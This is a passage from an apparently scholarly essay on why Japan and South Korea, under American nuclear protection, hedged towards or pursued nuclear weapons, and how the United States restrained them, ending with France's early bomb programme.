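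Sato may not have meant his remark as a serious threat, but it still gave him some leverage. Blankenship (2018) argues in *Promises under Pressure* that patrons give the most reassurance to allies that could credibly do without them, because reassurance discourages those allies from seeking alternatives. Japan had the industry to make a bomb plausible, and Sato got the promise of protection he wanted.

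In December 1967, under pressure from protests against visiting American warships, Sato announced what became the three non-nuclear principles: Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, produce them or permit their introduction into the country. In January 1968 he tried to limit the principles' effect by presenting them as one of four pillars of policy, alongside disarmament, American nuclear protection and peaceful nuclear energy. Parliament adopted the principles as national policy in 1971, but the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), which ruled Japan throughout this period, always refused to make them law.

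The ban on bringing nuclear weapons into Japan caused trouble almost at once, because Sato was negotiating for the return of Okinawa. The Americans wanted to keep nuclear weapons on the island and to keep using its bases for operations in Korea, Taiwan and Vietnam. Meanwhile, the opposition Socialists proposed a non-nuclear resolution in parliament. Under pressure from both sides, Sato complained that his own pledge had been "unnecessary". According to Lanoszka, he resolved the conflict by secretly agreeing to let the Americans bring nuclear weapons into Japan, in breach of the pledge. The United States returned Okinawa in 1972 and removed the warheads.

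An expert panel of the Japanese Foreign Ministry later reported another secret Cold War agreement that let American ships carrying nuclear weapons call at Japanese ports under certain conditions. Lu (2026) cites this finding in *Revising the Three Non-Nuclear Principles*, a column for China's state news agency, Xinhua. New Zealand lost its American guarantee in the 1980s because it insisted on knowing what visiting warships carried. Japan had much the same rule against nuclear-armed ships but kept its guarantee, probably because its governments took care not to insist on an answer.

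### The secret studies of 1968–70

Sato's government began to doubt in the spring of 1968 that the United States would stay committed to Asia. On 31 March Johnson announced that he would scale back the war against North Vietnam and not run for re-election. The American ambassador in Tokyo reported that many Japanese took the speech as an admission of defeat and that even friendly officials were recommending looser ties with the United States. Richard Nixon then told Asian allies to take on more of their own defence and began withdrawing troops from the region.

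Around this time, four university scholars wrote a two-volume study for Sato on whether Japan should have nuclear weapons. The first volume, from 1968, examined whether Japan could build them and weighed the technical, economic and organisational advantages and disadvantages. It made no recommendation, though Lanoszka says it advised Japan to keep the "economic and technical potential" to make nuclear weapons for the time being. The second volume, from 1970, covered strategy, politics and diplomacy and advised against an independent deterrent.

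One reason was Japan's lack of strategic depth. Its people and industry are crowded into a small area that a few weapons could devastate, and a Japanese force would have been worth having only if it could survive a first strike there. The paper also argued that a weapons programme would provoke both the communist powers and the United States. Japan would then have risked losing American protection before it had a replacement, the same danger that Rostow described to the West Germans in 1968.

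Few officials saw the study, and nobody has shown how much it influenced Sato. But its conclusion has held up inside the Japanese government. Albessard notes that none of the known studies, including one from 1995, favoured a weapons programme.

At the same time, Japan was improving its nuclear capabilities. In 1969 an official committee made gas centrifuges a national priority. Centrifuges enrich uranium for power stations and, if run for longer, for bombs. The programme started with a billion yen, and after some early success its budget grew tenfold.

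Lanoszka considers this hedging, partly because most of the increase came before the oil crisis of 1973. Albessard is more cautious and thinks it is impossible to prove that Japan's leaders ever had a coordinated strategy to keep a bomb within reach. The oil crisis can't have been the original motive, but energy policy could have been, since Japan had little fuel of its own before 1973 either. A government that wanted both reactor fuel and the option of building a bomb would have bought the same machines.

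### Nixon's opening to China

Japanese leaders had worried that the United States would make a deal with a communist power without consulting them. In 1967 Sato feared that the superpowers would present Japan with a fait accompli, and the American ambassador reported similar fears about a deal with China. Japan had antagonised China by supporting Taiwan, in line with American policy. Nixon then made his own approach to China, which led to his visit in February 1972.

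When Japanese officials learned of Nixon's opening to China, they feared a deal at their expense. Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger hoped to use Japan as a counterweight to China, but Japan restored relations with China in 1972. In a 1975 survey, at the end of the Vietnam War, respondents had little confidence in American guarantees but still supported the security treaty.

The Chinese leaders also wanted to know whether Japan would build nuclear weapons. Premier Zhou Enlai told Kissinger that Japan lacked only the warhead. Nixon assured Zhou that the United States opposed a nuclear-armed Japan, although by Lanoszka's account Nixon had supported the idea as a way of balancing the communist powers. Prime Minister Kakuei Tanaka made use of the uncertainty. He told Nixon that he had warned the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, not to give the Japanese too rough a time, because they were quite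 capable of making nuclear weapons. As long as nobody was sure of its intentions, Japan could get some of the benefit of a bomb without building one.

### Why ratification took six years

Japan signed the NPT in February 1970 mostly for reasons unrelated to nuclear weapons. The historian Ayako Kusunoki suspects that Sato timed the signature to help win a nuclear-free Okinawa. His government made ratification conditional on progress towards disarmament, security guarantees for states without nuclear weapons and equal access to civilian nuclear technology. As in West Germany, politicians disliked a treaty that permanently ranked Britain and France above their own growing country, and industry feared that inspectors would steal its secrets.

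Prime Minister Takeo Miki reopened the question of ratifying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1974. His strongest opponents were nationalists in his own party, who wanted Japan to keep its options open. They pointed out that the treaty would bind Japan for many years, while the United States could end the alliance with one year's notice.

Miki needed two agreements to win over enough of the party. Early in 1975, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) accepted inspection terms as favourable as Euratom's, allowing Japan to partly inspect itself. In April his foreign minister, Kiichi Miyazawa, came back from Washington with a statement that the United States would defend Japan against nuclear or conventional attack. Some hawks still voted against the treaty, but parliament ratified it in June 1976.

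American officials told Miki's government privately that they hoped for early ratification, but otherwise stayed out of the debate. Tanaka had asked them to stay out in November 1974, when he told President Gerald Ford that the Japanese had a "special sensitivity" about nuclear weapons. Kissinger promised not to bring the subject up.

### The Tokai dispute

By 1977 Japan was ready to test a small plant at Tokai, built with French technology, to extract plutonium from spent reactor fuel. Japan wanted the plutonium for breeder reactors, which produce more fissile material than they consume, and hoped these would let it import less oil and uranium.

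The United States could stop the reprocessing plant because it supplied about 90 percent of Japan's uranium and enrichment services, and a 1972 agreement gave it a legal right to intervene in reprocessing. President Jimmy Carter's administration objected to the plant. India had used plutonium from a civilian research reactor in its 1974 nuclear explosion, which had made American officials warier of such projects.

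Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda called the plant a "life or death issue". Japanese officials also thought the American position was discriminatory, because members of the European Community faced no such veto over fuel of American origin. A memorandum for Carter's national security adviser warned that a refusal would cause bitter resentment and lead the Japanese to question the value of the NPT they had just ratified.

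In September 1977 the two governments agreed that Tokai could operate for a two-year trial, and Japan postponed its breeder programme. Japan kept its fuel cycle, and Carter gave up most of what he wanted. Lanoszka cites one analysis that attributes his concessions to the Soviet military build-up near Japan, which made it a bad time to alienate an ally, and another that holds he was unwilling to risk the alliance over the issue.

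### What 45 tons of plutonium implies

Japan has since built up more plutonium than any other NPT member without nuclear weapons. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why U.S. Allies in Asia Are Chasing Nuclear Energy* quotes the columnist Daniel Sneider's figure of 45 tons, of which eight are in Japan. The rest is in Britain and France, which reprocessed Japanese fuel. The IAEA assumes eight kilograms could be enough for one bomb, so the eight tons in Japan would in principle be enough for about a thousand.

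Sneider misleadingly calls this plutonium weapons-grade. Plutonium from ordinary power-station fuel contains more of the isotopes that make a bomb harder to design and its yield harder to predict. It could still be used in a weapon, so Japan would not have to start by producing fissile material. But the stock is little help in estimating how soon Japan could have a usable arsenal.

According to Albessard, Japan has not fully mastered detonation, warhead metallurgy or making a warhead small enough for a missile. It would also have to break its own 1955 law and the NPT. Inspectors monitor its nuclear material, and Albessard finds it inconceivable that China, North Korea or Russia would fail to notice a programme, so Japan would be most exposed while it was still building. The size of the plutonium stock is also poor evidence of intent. Japan meant to burn the plutonium in reactors but has never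 got the full fuel cycle working, which would leave a surplus whether or not anyone wanted a bomb.

### Norms, security or economics?

Public revulsion at nuclear weapons explains much of how Japan accepted protection, including the three principles, the secrecy around Johnson's assurance and the absence of an Asian version of the Multilateral Force, which some American officials briefly considered. It explains less about why Japan did not build a bomb, since its leaders repeatedly studied the idea and rejected it on practical grounds. Public opinion was also mixed. In a 1976 poll, almost half of respondents said they were uncomfortable that Japan had no nuclear weapons.

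The Chinese threat explains Sato's request in 1965 but fits the later dates badly. The centrifuge push came in 1969, five years after the Chinese test, and Japan ratified the NPT in 1976, shortly before the Soviet Union began a large build-up in its far east. Lanoszka argues that doubts about American commitment after 1968 caused the hedging. That fits the centrifuge push better, but it explains the ratification less well, because Japan gave up its legal freedom to build a bomb soon after the Americans had lost in Vietnam. Lanoszka attributes that decision mostly to domestic politics, though the assurance Miyazawa obtained helped.

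The political scientist Etel Solingen emphasises that a bomb would have endangered the trade-led growth on which Japan's leaders depended for their political survival. That is a good reason not to build one, but Lanoszka replies that the trade strategy only worked if the American guarantee was sound.

Japan's dependence on American trade also gave the United States less power over it than one might expect. Japanese exports to the United States rose from $2.4 billion in 1965 to over $9 billion in 1972. An American official calculated that the share of Japan's production sent to the United States was eight times the share of American production sent to Japan, but warned that a trade conflict would hurt both countries. The United States had better leverage in uranium but hardly used it.

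The most plausible explanation combines these accounts. American protection made a bomb unnecessary, the risks Japan would have faced while building one made it unattractive, and public opinion made it politically difficult. Keeping the nuclear option open was easier because the necessary plants also served energy policy, and the United States chose not to obstruct it.

### The argument over the third principle, 2025–26

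Japanese opinion is still mixed. In 2023, 66.8 percent of Japanese supported efforts towards nuclear disarmament, while 85 percent wanted to keep American nuclear protection. But confidence in that protection has weakened. The Cipher Brief's *The Nuclear Umbrella is Bent, Not Broken* notes that neither the 2025 US National Security Strategy nor the 2026 National Defense Strategy explicitly mentions extended deterrence. The Trump administration has also moved Marines from Japan to the Middle East for the war with Iran.

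Sanae Takaichi wrote in 2024 that the ban on introducing nuclear weapons was not "realistic". In November 2025, as prime minister, she declined to confirm that the three non-nuclear principles would survive a review of Japan's security strategy. The next month one of her advisers told reporters that Japan should have nuclear weapons. In June 2026 her coalition partner, the Japan Innovation Party, called for a "realistic review" of the ban. Xinhua's *Japan PM's Office pressed JIP to go further in calling for review* (2026) relays a *Mainichi Shimbun* report that her office had encouraged the party because her own party, the LDP, was unwilling to say such things itself.

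One motive is a new American nuclear-armed cruise missile with an estimated range of 2,000 to 2,500 kilometres. The US Navy expects to deploy it in the early 2030s. Submarines carrying it could operate near Japan, and the Navy would probably want them to call at its base in Yokosuka, but the principles as written would not allow those visits.

By November 2026 the government was leaning towards keeping all three non-nuclear principles and adding an exception for emergencies, according to *Japan Mulls Allowing Nuclear Weapons Entry in Emergencies* (2026), a report by the news agency Jiji Press. The exception would be modelled on a 2010 statement by Katsuya Okada, then foreign minister, who told parliament that if Japan's security depended on a temporary port call by a nuclear-armed American ship, the government of the day would have to decide, at the risk of its political future, and explain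 itself to the public. A final decision is due by the end of the year.

Xinhua's *Japanese gov't eyes removing reference to non-nuclear principles from arms export document* (2026) reports that the government is also considering removing a reference to the three non-nuclear principles from its arms-export rules, which has raised doubts even inside the ruling party. Protests have been frequent, but public opinion is closely divided. In 2023, 46 percent of Japanese wanted to keep the three principles and 39 percent wanted to revise the ban on bringing nuclear weapons into Japan.

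Albessard interprets the debate as an attempt to strengthen the alliance rather than a step towards a Japanese bomb, and the proposals support that interpretation. An emergency exception would let American weapons into Japan under American control. It would also openly permit something like what Sato conceded in secret.

### How Japan and South Korea would react to each other

In June 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, published a survey of officials, legislators, academics and executives in Japan and South Korea. Nearly 80 percent of the Japanese respondents and 75 percent of the South Koreans opposed nuclear weapons for their own country or were uncertain. The Star's *Japan, South Korea not for nuclear weapons* (2026) reports that support in each country could rise rapidly if the other went nuclear first. CSIS's experts thought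 this could affect support more than a cut in American troops would.

The figures for opposition include undecided people, so they overstate how firm it is. About 80 percent of the Japanese public do not support getting nuclear weapons, in line with the experts, while a 2024 poll found over 72 percent of South Koreans in favour. If either country does start building nuclear weapons, it is more likely to be South Korea.

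Albessard doubts that Japan would follow South Korea in building nuclear weapons. Soviet, Chinese and North Korean weapons did not push Japan into building its own, and he thinks a friendly democracy's weapons are even less likely to. But the American umbrella was supposed to deter those adversaries. A South Korean bomb would show that another ally under the same umbrella had stopped trusting it, and the Japanese respondents who favoured nuclear weapons were most worried about a lack of long-term American commitment.

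## South Korea: a weapons programme stopped by its protector

South Korea had the visible protection that Adenauer wanted and that Japanese leaders preferred to keep out of sight. After the Korean War armistice of July 1953, the United States signed a defence treaty with the South and kept a large force there, adding nuclear weapons in 1958. During the 1960s more than 50,000 American soldiers served in the country, and the United States commanded the South Korean army even in peacetime. Park Chung Hee, the general who took power in a coup in 1961, started a nuclear weapons programme anyway.

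### The division that left in 1971

South Koreans had seen American troops leave before, in 1949, and North Korea invaded the next year. In 1975 a member of the National Security Council staff sent Henry Kissinger an old paper on the 1949 decision and remarked that the war might not have happened if the troops had stayed.

By the late 1960s Park also had reason to doubt that the Americans would hit back when North Korea attacked. In January 1968 North Korean commandos tried to kill him at his residence, the Blue House, and shortly afterwards North Korean patrol boats captured an American ship, the USS *Pueblo*. Park wanted the United States to promise that it would retaliate automatically after another such raid, but President Johnson's envoy, Cyrus Vance, refused. The next year North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane, and again the United States did not retaliate.

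In 1969 President Richard Nixon announced the Nixon Doctrine, under which the United States would keep its treaty commitments and its nuclear umbrella but expect its allies to do more of their own fighting. Park thought he had earned an exemption because he had sent about 50,000 soldiers to fight beside the Americans in Vietnam. When he met Nixon in San Francisco that August and asked about troop withdrawals, he got no direct answer. Within months Nixon told Kissinger that it was time to halve the American presence in Korea, and in March 1970 he ordered one of the two infantry divisions out by the middle of 1971. According to Lanoszka, the number of troops fell from 61,000 to 40,000. Burr (2017), in *The United States and South Korea’s Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I*, reports a cut of 20,000 from 63,000.

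Park called the news a "profound shock" and asked for a five-year delay. American attempts to calm him went badly. In August 1970, Vice President Spiro Agnew told a press conference in Seoul that all the troops would be gone within five years. At about the same time, Park's government set up the Agency for Defense Development and the Weapons Exploitation Committee to look into making nuclear weapons.

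Nobody has found a document in which Park connects the two events. His papers may not have survived his assassination in 1979, and Lanoszka admits that his own evidence for the connection is indirect. Burr cites interviews with former officials by the historian Se Young Jang, who considers the withdrawal a major catalyst. North Korea's attacks are the obvious alternative explanation, but they can't be separated cleanly from the withdrawal. They made it more alarming, and the mild American response to them had already shaken Park's confidence. Lanoszka does have one good argument that Park relied on the troops for reassurance. A third of the American soldiers left while the number of American nuclear weapons in South Korea stayed about the same, so the withdrawal should have bothered Park much less if the warheads had been what reassured him.

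### What Park's programme consisted of

Work began in 1972 under the name Project 890. A few physicists and an explosives technician worked on a weapon design, but getting plutonium was harder. South Korea had little nuclear material, and most of its technology came from the United States. *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers* (Choi and Lee, 2024) explains that a 1956 agreement barred South Korea from reprocessing American-supplied fuel without American consent.

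Park's officials therefore looked for other suppliers. They signed a contract with a French company, Saint-Gobain, for a reprocessing plant, and another with a Belgian company for equipment to make mixed nuclear fuel. They also wanted a type of research reactor from Canada that was well suited to producing weapons-grade plutonium. Canadian diplomats were reluctant to supply it, and they had a strong reason to be careful after India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor.

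The South Koreans insisted that the French plant was for study and training, and their ambassador in Washington said it was too small to matter. Robert Ingersoll, the US deputy secretary of state, answered that a year of uninterrupted operation could yield 20 kilograms of plutonium, enough for about three bombs like the one dropped on Nagasaki. The ambassador conceded that this point was "devastating".

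It is less clear that Park had firmly decided to build a bomb. He reportedly told Korean journalists that he had ordered his scientists to make one by 1977. American analysts first thought South Korea could have one by 1980, then estimated in January 1975 that it could have weapons and missiles within ten years. A State Department memorandum to Kissinger, Habib and Lord (1975), in *Korean Reprocessing*, records a disagreement within the department. Most of the bureaus involved believed South Korea was working on a weapon, or on the ability to make one at short notice. The science bureau thought Park might only be preparing an option for later, which would make the programme closer to hedging. Both sides agreed that he could do neither without a reprocessing plant, which gave the Americans a single target.

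### How the United States stopped the French plant

In July 1974 the American embassy in Seoul reported a "visceral feeling" that senior South Korean defence planners wanted nuclear weapons eventually. By early 1975 American officials were convinced of it. Lodal and Elliott warned Kissinger in *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing* that a reprocessing plant in South Korea would lead North Korea to ask its allies for one too, and that China and the Soviet Union might see a threat to their own territory. The ambassador in Seoul, Richard Sneider, advised against "pussy-footing".

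The United States first told South Korea that their existing cooperation agreement gave Washington a veto over reprocessing any fuel used in American-built reactors, and South Korea accepted this interpretation in the summer of 1975. Canada, which was selling South Korea a power reactor, negotiated a similar veto. The two vetoes left the French plant with very little fuel it could lawfully process. Canadian pressure also helped persuade Park to ratify the NPT in April 1975.

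At the same time, American diplomats found that the French did not care much about the contract. France's representative at the International Atomic Energy Agency said that there wasn't much money in reprocessing sales. He said his government would not object if South Korea cancelled the contract, provided that somebody reimbursed Saint-Gobain, which had spent about $4 million.

Sneider waited until then to ask the South Koreans to cancel. He warned that going ahead would endanger an American loan for Kori 2, the country's second nuclear power reactor. The threat was believable because Congress was already holding up the money. A 1975 State Department cable reports that two members had postponed hearings on the loan, and that the export licence for the first fuel shipment to Kori 1 was also in question. In exchange for cancellation, Sneider offered American support for a reprocessing plant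 that several East Asian countries would share.

The South Koreans refused in September and again in October. They particularly resented the comparison with Japan, which was buying a much larger plant from the French and, unlike South Korea, had not yet ratified the NPT. The Americans replied that Japan had made its plans years earlier and had a far bigger nuclear industry. Sneider added that Japan was not on the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas. These differences were real, but the South Koreans were also right that the two allies were being treated differently. The United States trusted Japan more and had less power over it.

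In November 1975 Habib and Lord gave Kissinger several options:

1. Accept the plant, with American access to it and limits on how much plutonium South Korea could keep.
2. Ask Park to postpone it for two or three years, while hinting that the United States understood his interest in a future weapon.
3. Ask for a five-year postponement without the hint.
4. Press harder for cancellation, with help from Canada and France.
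5. Do all this and also ask France to consider cancelling the sale itself.

Sneider, who had earlier wanted a firm line, now favoured the short postponement with the hint. Habib and Lord objected that this would condone a South Korean bomb and leave the United States open to blackmail whenever it wanted to withdraw troops. They preferred to press harder, because they thought that Park was partly bluffing and that he expected the Americans to give in. Under their option, American officials would tell the South Koreans that the administration would withdraw its request to Congress for $249 million in credits for Kori 2, and that future government cooperation on nuclear energy was at risk. Kissinger chose this option on 2 December.

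American pressure worked within two months. In a cable of 14 January 1976, which the State Department (1976) forwarded to its embassy in Ottawa, Sneider reported what the deputy prime minister, Nam, had told him. South Korea had come a "long way" towards cancelling the French contract, Nam said, but needed more time and assurances of American help. He worried most about the Canadian reactor agreement, which had to be signed by 26 January, because Canada might refuse to sign while the French contract stood. Sneider replied that the simplest solution was to cancel at once.

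South Korea gave up the plant that month. Kissinger later agreed with the Canadian foreign minister that their governments had delivered a "knockout blow", according to History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*.

The Americans tried to avoid embarrassing Park. In the U.S. Embassy in Seoul's *ROK Nuclear Reprocessing* (1976), Sneider advised that the United States could stop the programme without a "humiliating loss of face and prestige" for him. The Americans kept the dispute as private as they could and offered training and continued nuclear cooperation. President Gerald Ford had promised Park in November 1974 that American troops would stay in South Korea. When the Defense Department proposed restructuring its forces there, Kissinger advised Ford that it was the wrong time even to plan such changes.

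Choi and Lee think Park got what he wanted. In June 1975 he had told the *Washington Post* that if the Americans removed their umbrella, "we have to start developing our nuclear capability to save ourselves". They argue that he was willing to stop well before January 1976 but held out for better terms. The assurances he received fit this view. That does not mean he started the programme as a bargaining chip, since he kept it secret for several years.

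### Why a reactor loan was enough

The $249 million mattered because South Korea was industrialising quickly and running short of energy. Its coal and oil imports each grew about twentyfold between 1960 and 1975, and the imported share of its energy rose from less than 10 percent to more than half. The government planned to relieve the shortage with nuclear power. American reactors suited its needs best, American companies supplied most of the enriched uranium on the world market, and the United States accounted for most of South Korea's debt and trade. Park would have had to risk his country's electricity supply for a small plutonium plant with no urgent civilian use.

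Even so, the Americans could not have stopped the programme alone. Habib and Lord noted that the more easily South Korea could buy reactors elsewhere, the less leverage the United States had, and French companies were discussing selling it two. If France had wanted the business badly enough to finance those reactors and deliver the reprocessing plant, the threat to withhold American credits would have put much less pressure on South Korea.

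Lanoszka also notes that the programme was young and easy to cancel. South Korea had not yet finished its first power reactor, whereas West Germany had a large nuclear industry. The case therefore shows that economic pressure can stop an ally that still has to buy the essential equipment, but not that it can make an ally give up something it already has.

It is less clear whether the Americans also threatened to end the alliance. According to the journalist Don Oberdorfer, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld warned in May 1976 of a review of the whole relationship, and later interviews attribute stronger threats to Kissinger and others. Lanoszka found no direct documentary evidence of an unambiguous threat to end the treaty. He gives more weight to a note in which the British ambassador in Seoul recorded Sneider saying that he had orders to threaten to end economic aid and withdraw American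 nuclear weapons.

The memorandum from Habib and Lord partly supports Lanoszka, because the approach they recommended explicitly excluded threats to the political and security relationship. But the approach also involved telling the South Koreans that the plant would affect America's ability to sustain "our overall bilateral relationship". Sneider had already asked a South Korean official whether his country was ready to jeopardise its partnership with the United States in "broad political and security areas". With North Korean artillery within range of Seoul, the South Korean government did not need an explicit threat to understand that its security was at stake, and neither had West Germany's.

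Lodal and Elliott had warned in 1975 that success might not last, because South Korea would still have reasons to want a bomb, and the next American president strengthened those reasons.

### Carter's withdrawal plan

Jimmy Carter promised during the 1976 election campaign to withdraw all American ground troops from South Korea. He disliked Park's repressive government and wanted to shift attention from Asia to Europe. In May 1977 he ordered a complete withdrawal by 1982, starting with a brigade of at least 6,000 soldiers by late 1978. The White House had not wanted an analysis of the probable consequences.

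Park had only recently suspended the weapons programme. Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*, drawing on a 1978 CIA report, dates the suspension of the whole programme to December 1976, 11 months after he gave up the French plant. But some of the work continued, partly in response to the planned withdrawal. In November 1976, the month of Carter's election, Park reportedly told his senior economic adviser to develop the nuclear industry fully, "without making much noise". His foreign minister told a legislative committee that South Korea could decide for itself about nuclear weapons if national security required it.

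In mid-1977 a South Korean nuclear scientist suggested to Sneider that the United States could settle the matter by giving his country the same nuclear umbrella as Japan. Sneider was astonished, since South Korea already had a treaty and American nuclear weapons on its soil. But the South Koreans had always taken those weapons as the promise of nuclear protection. American officials had seldom said publicly that the umbrella covered Korea, because the warheads seemed to make such a statement unnecessary. If the United States withdrew the warheads along with its troops, South Korea would have neither the weapons nor a public commitment like the one Japan had obtained.

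Carter wanted Park to know that any move to produce nuclear weapons would end the security relationship. Lanoszka calls this threat vacuous, because Carter was already planning to dismantle much of that relationship. Ford's officials had earlier threatened to withhold a reactor loan while promising that US troops would stay, so Park had something to gain from complying.

Carter eventually dropped the plan. American generals had opposed it, leading Democrats in Congress had criticised it, and North Korea's army seemed to be growing stronger. South Korea did not resume a full weapons programme, but in the 1980s, after Park's death, its scientists broke the country's inspection agreements by experimenting with plutonium separation and uranium enrichment. Lanoszka treats these experiments as a reason not to overstate the American success of 1976. They suggest continuing interest in the technology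 but are weak evidence that any later government decided to build a bomb.

### From warheads to consultation

President George H. W. Bush withdrew the last American nuclear weapons from South Korea in 1991, as part of a worldwide withdrawal of short-range weapons from land bases and ships. President Roh Tae-woo declared the peninsula nuclear-free, and the two Koreas agreed to keep it free of nuclear weapons. When North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006, South Korea still had American troops and an American promise of protection, but no American warheads on its territory.

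In early 2023 President Yoon Suk-yeol publicly raised the possibility of a South Korean bomb. *Kim's Nukes, Yoon's Qualms*, based on expert interviews and polls, attributes interest in one to an enduring fear of American abandonment. That April, Yoon and President Joe Biden issued the Washington Declaration, in which the United States promised to make every effort to consult South Korea about any use of nuclear weapons on the peninsula. The two governments also created a Nuclear Consultative Group for planning and sharing information, and Yoon reaffirmed that South Korea would keep to the NPT.

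The consultative group resembles the one that West Germany received in place of the Multilateral Force, but South Korea has no dual-key arrangement. The group's 2024 guidelines limit South Korea's part in an American nuclear operation to exercises and training (Sohn and Lee 2026, *The Goldilocks Fallacy*). Only Americans would deliver the weapons, so South Korea has no veto.

Vipin Narang, the American official who co-chaired the group's 2024 meeting, defended this arrangement in Seoul in July 2026. He argued that weapons based in South Korea might not be fully usable in a war and would distract from conventional missions. He preferred a nuclear cruise missile on American submarines. Sohn and Lee object that he conflates three questions, namely which American weapons are meant for Korea, where they should be, and who should fire them. They argue that South Korea could have a say in the first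 even if the United States decides the other two. Lind and Press (2025) go further and recommend a nuclear sharing agreement as a compromise between a guarantee they find questionable and a national bomb that would be costly.

The United States looks unlikely to return the warheads to South Korea. A South Korean opposition legislator quoted in *US unlikely to send tactical nuclear weapons back to Korean Peninsula* (Bahk, 2026) said they would have to be kept at air bases whose locations North Korea knows, which would make those bases early targets. The Pentagon is reportedly drafting a strategy that relies more on short-range nuclear weapons, but it could operate them from Japan or Guam.

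The Declaration seems to have reassured the public only briefly. The Korea Daily's *Support for South Korea’s nuclear armament grows as confidence in U.S. waning* reports polls on whether South Korea should have nuclear weapons if North Korea kept its own. Support fell from 69.6 percent in 2022 to 58.5 percent after the Declaration, then rose to 71.4 percent a year later.

### Can a more credible promise increase support for a bomb?

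When Healey spoke of reassuring the Europeans, he assumed that allies grow calmer as American retaliation becomes more certain. The political scientist Lauren Sukin tested this assumption with survey experiments on representative samples of South Koreans in 2018 and 2019. She varied what respondents were told about how likely the United States was to use nuclear weapons in response to a North Korean attack, then measured their support for a South Korean bomb. Sukin (2021), in *Yongusil 103*, reports that 58 percent supported one in the 2019 baseline, compared with 71 percent of those told that the United States would very probably answer a nuclear attack with nuclear weapons.

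Highly credible guarantees also produced more support than guarantees of low credibility. Reading about a North Korean attack might by itself make people want a bomb, but that would not explain this difference, because both groups had read about one.

Sukin's explanation is that many South Koreans fear a nuclear war that the United States starts or escalates on their behalf. The war would take place in Korea, so the United States can take more risks than South Korea can. A majority of respondents thought the United States would drag their country into an avoidable conflict, and some said they wanted a bomb "to contain the United States". People who opposed using nuclear weapons reacted most strongly to a credible guarantee. Other respondents feared abandonment, as the older theory predicts, and could also want a bomb.

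Sukin later ran a similar experiment with 1,233 people in Britain, using a scenario in which Russia attacks a NATO country. *How Credible Nuclear Security Guarantees Backfire* reports that a credible American guarantee again increased fears of an American-driven conflict and raised support for spending more on British nuclear forces. Britain is a demanding test because it already has its own nuclear weapons and unusually close relations with the United States.

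Answering a survey has no consequences for the respondent, though. Among the South Koreans who favoured a bomb in 2019, 72 percent still did after reading that sanctions would certainly follow. Park, who could ignore public opinion, gave up his reprocessing plant when the Americans threatened to withhold credit for one reactor. A government that had to find fuel and money under sanctions might be less willing to hold out than its voters say they would be.

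Kim and Jeong (2025), in *Preventive Nuclearization*, explain the same puzzle by arguing that South Koreans who want a bomb trust the umbrella today but doubt that it will last. In a 2023 poll, 90 percent of South Koreans expected the United States to respond to a North Korean nuclear attack, although only 34 percent expected it to use nuclear weapons. But 61 percent thought China would probably overtake the United States as the leading power, and people who worried about such shifts were more likely to want a bomb. This is a correlation in one poll, so it is weaker evidence of cause than Sukin's experiment, in which she assigned the guarantees. But Kim and Jeong's explanation is closer to what seems to have moved Park in 1970, when the warheads were still in place and the troops were starting to leave.

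The two explanations call for different remedies. If South Koreans fear American recklessness, flying more bombers overhead could make matters worse, and giving South Korea a greater say over their use would help. If they fear that the Americans will leave in 20 years, a say in today's planning does little. A third survey experiment, *Reassuring Allies in Times of Crisis*, found that American military signals and statements of support made South Koreans feel safer from North Korean attack. This finding fits both explanations, since people can feel protected now and still want their own weapon.

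### Enrichment and the exercise cut of August 2026

In March 2025, 76.2 percent of South Koreans polled supported building a national nuclear weapon, the highest figure since the Asan Institute, a research institute in Seoul, began asking in 2010. In a separate question, 66.3 percent wanted American warheads back in the country, so many respondents supported both. The officials and experts whom CSIS surveyed in 2026 were far more cautious, and they would bear more responsibility for the consequences.

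South Korea has been seeking the technology that the United States denied it in the 1970s. In a November 2025 joint fact sheet, the United States said it supported a process leading to South Korean uranium enrichment and reprocessing for peaceful uses. Both would serve South Korea's large nuclear power industry. They would also allow nuclear hedging, which is why some South Koreans who do not want a bomb yet support them.

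On 16 August 2026 President Donald Trump called North Korea "unthreatening and respectful" in a social media post and ordered his defense secretary to scale back joint exercises with South Korea. As in 1971, the treaty and the nuclear promise did not change. But the 2024 guidelines limit South Korea's role in an American nuclear operation to exercises and training. If the cuts reach the nuclear exercises, South Korea will keep its seat in the consultative group but have very little to do there.

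## France: refusing the offer that Britain took

France helped found NATO in 1949, hosted American bases and lay behind the American divisions in West Germany. The United States opposed a French bomb, as it later opposed a South Korean one, but it had much less to withhold from France. South Korea under Park Chung Hee needed a reprocessing plant, reactors and a loan from abroad, whereas France had its own physicists, uranium and plutonium-producing reactors. France tested a nuclear weapon in February 1960. Three years later it turned down American missiles that Britain had just accepted on similar terms.

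### From Indochina to Suez

De Gaulle created a French atomic energy commission in 1945, when he led the provisional government. For ten years the commission looked for ore, built laboratories and trained scientists. An article from about 1964 in Air & Space Forces Magazine dates the military programme to 1955, when de Gaulle was out of power.

The governments of those years had two reasons to doubt the United States. The first came in the spring of 1954, when a Vietnamese communist army surrounded a French garrison at Dien Bien Phu. The Americans were already paying for most of the French war in Indochina, and France asked them for air strikes. President Eisenhower would not act without support from Congress and Britain. Both withheld it, and the garrison surrendered in May. That December Prime Minister Pierre Mendès France, who had made peace in Indochina, called ministers and officials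 together to discuss a bomb. Historians disagree about whether he decided anything, but the work went ahead. West German rearmament, which France had just agreed to allow, gave him another motive.

Suez did more damage. Egypt nationalised the canal in July 1956, and that autumn, in coordination with Israel, Britain and France attacked Egypt to take it back. The Soviet Union threatened them with rockets. The United States opposed the invasion and withheld the financial help that Britain needed to defend the pound. Britain stopped within days, and France could not go on alone. On 30 November the French defence ministry and the atomic commission agreed on a programme of work towards a nuclear test.

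Both crises showed French leaders that the United States would protect them only where its own interests were at stake, and might even side against them. It had not broken a promise in either case, because the NATO treaty covered neither Indochina nor Egypt. British leaders were also humiliated at Suez, but they came away determined not to quarrel with the Americans again. They still believed Britain needed its own bomb. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Harold Macmillan was still citing Khrushchev's rocket threats in 1962 as a reason for Britain to keep its own nuclear force.

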